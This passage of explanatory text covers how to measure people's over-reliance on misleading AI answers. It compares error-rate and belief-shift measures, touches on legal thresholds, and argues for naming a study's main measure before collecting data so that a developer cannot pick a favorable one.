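Over-reliance alone is a poor way to compare models because it doesn't reflect how often each one gives misleading answers. Suppose one model gives 10 misleading answers per 100 questions and people accept half of them, while another gives 4 and people accept 80%. The second model has higher over-reliance, but it misleads people 3.2 times per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the first. For questions without an answer key, researchers can compare belief shifts, though these measure influence rather than harm.

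When researchers compare versions of an interface, they should keep the answers identical, as in the test of uncertainty displays. Otherwise they can't tell whether the display or the answers caused a difference in results. They should count the errors that people catch by checking as well as the clicks.

Legal thresholds depend on what the law prohibits. A shift in belief isn't enough to trigger the EU's ban on manipulative AI. But a consumer protection rule against misleading statements could reasonably use a belief measure, because such a rule is meant to stop the statements before anyone loses money.

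Social harm is the hardest measure to estimate because it needs a value for every part of the formula for the AI's actual users. The probabilities can come from experiments, the number of people exposed from company data, and the losses from court or insurance records. These sources describe different people, so a range is more honest than a single total.

### Naming the main measure in advance

Every measure in the invented comparison is defensible, so a developer can choose the one that favors its preferred safeguard. A company that had already built the warning could truthfully announce that the warning reduces the number of misleading answers people accept by 25%, and a company that preferred the excerpt could truthfully announce that the excerpt improves discernment by a third. Readers of either announcement would not know that the other safeguard did better on another measure.

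Each extra test also raises the risk of a false alarm, a difference that is due only to chance. With five independent measures the risk reaches about 23%, though it is likely to be lower when the measures come from the same people and overlap. Researchers who choose the main measure after seeing the results can choose the false alarm without intending to deceive.

Naming the main measure before collecting data removes that choice. Researchers also need to set the formula in advance, because over-reliance has several definitions, and the time of measurement, because persistence depends on the date of the follow-up. The comparison group and the smallest difference that would matter need to be set then too.

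Researchers who name a main measure can still report others, which helps if they name the wrong one. A team that planned to study only accuracy could miss that misleading explanations drew an extra 44 of every hundred answers from the medical students to the promoted option. Naming a main measure lets readers see which result the researchers set out to test and which ones they noticed along the way. If another measure gives a surprising result, it can become the main measure of the next study.

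A plan can also set a limit on side effects. The developer might name discernment as the main measure and decide beforehand to reject any safeguard that makes people turn down more than 40 extra right answers out of 800. The warning, which makes them turn down 120 extra, would fail even though it also makes them accept fewer misleading answers.
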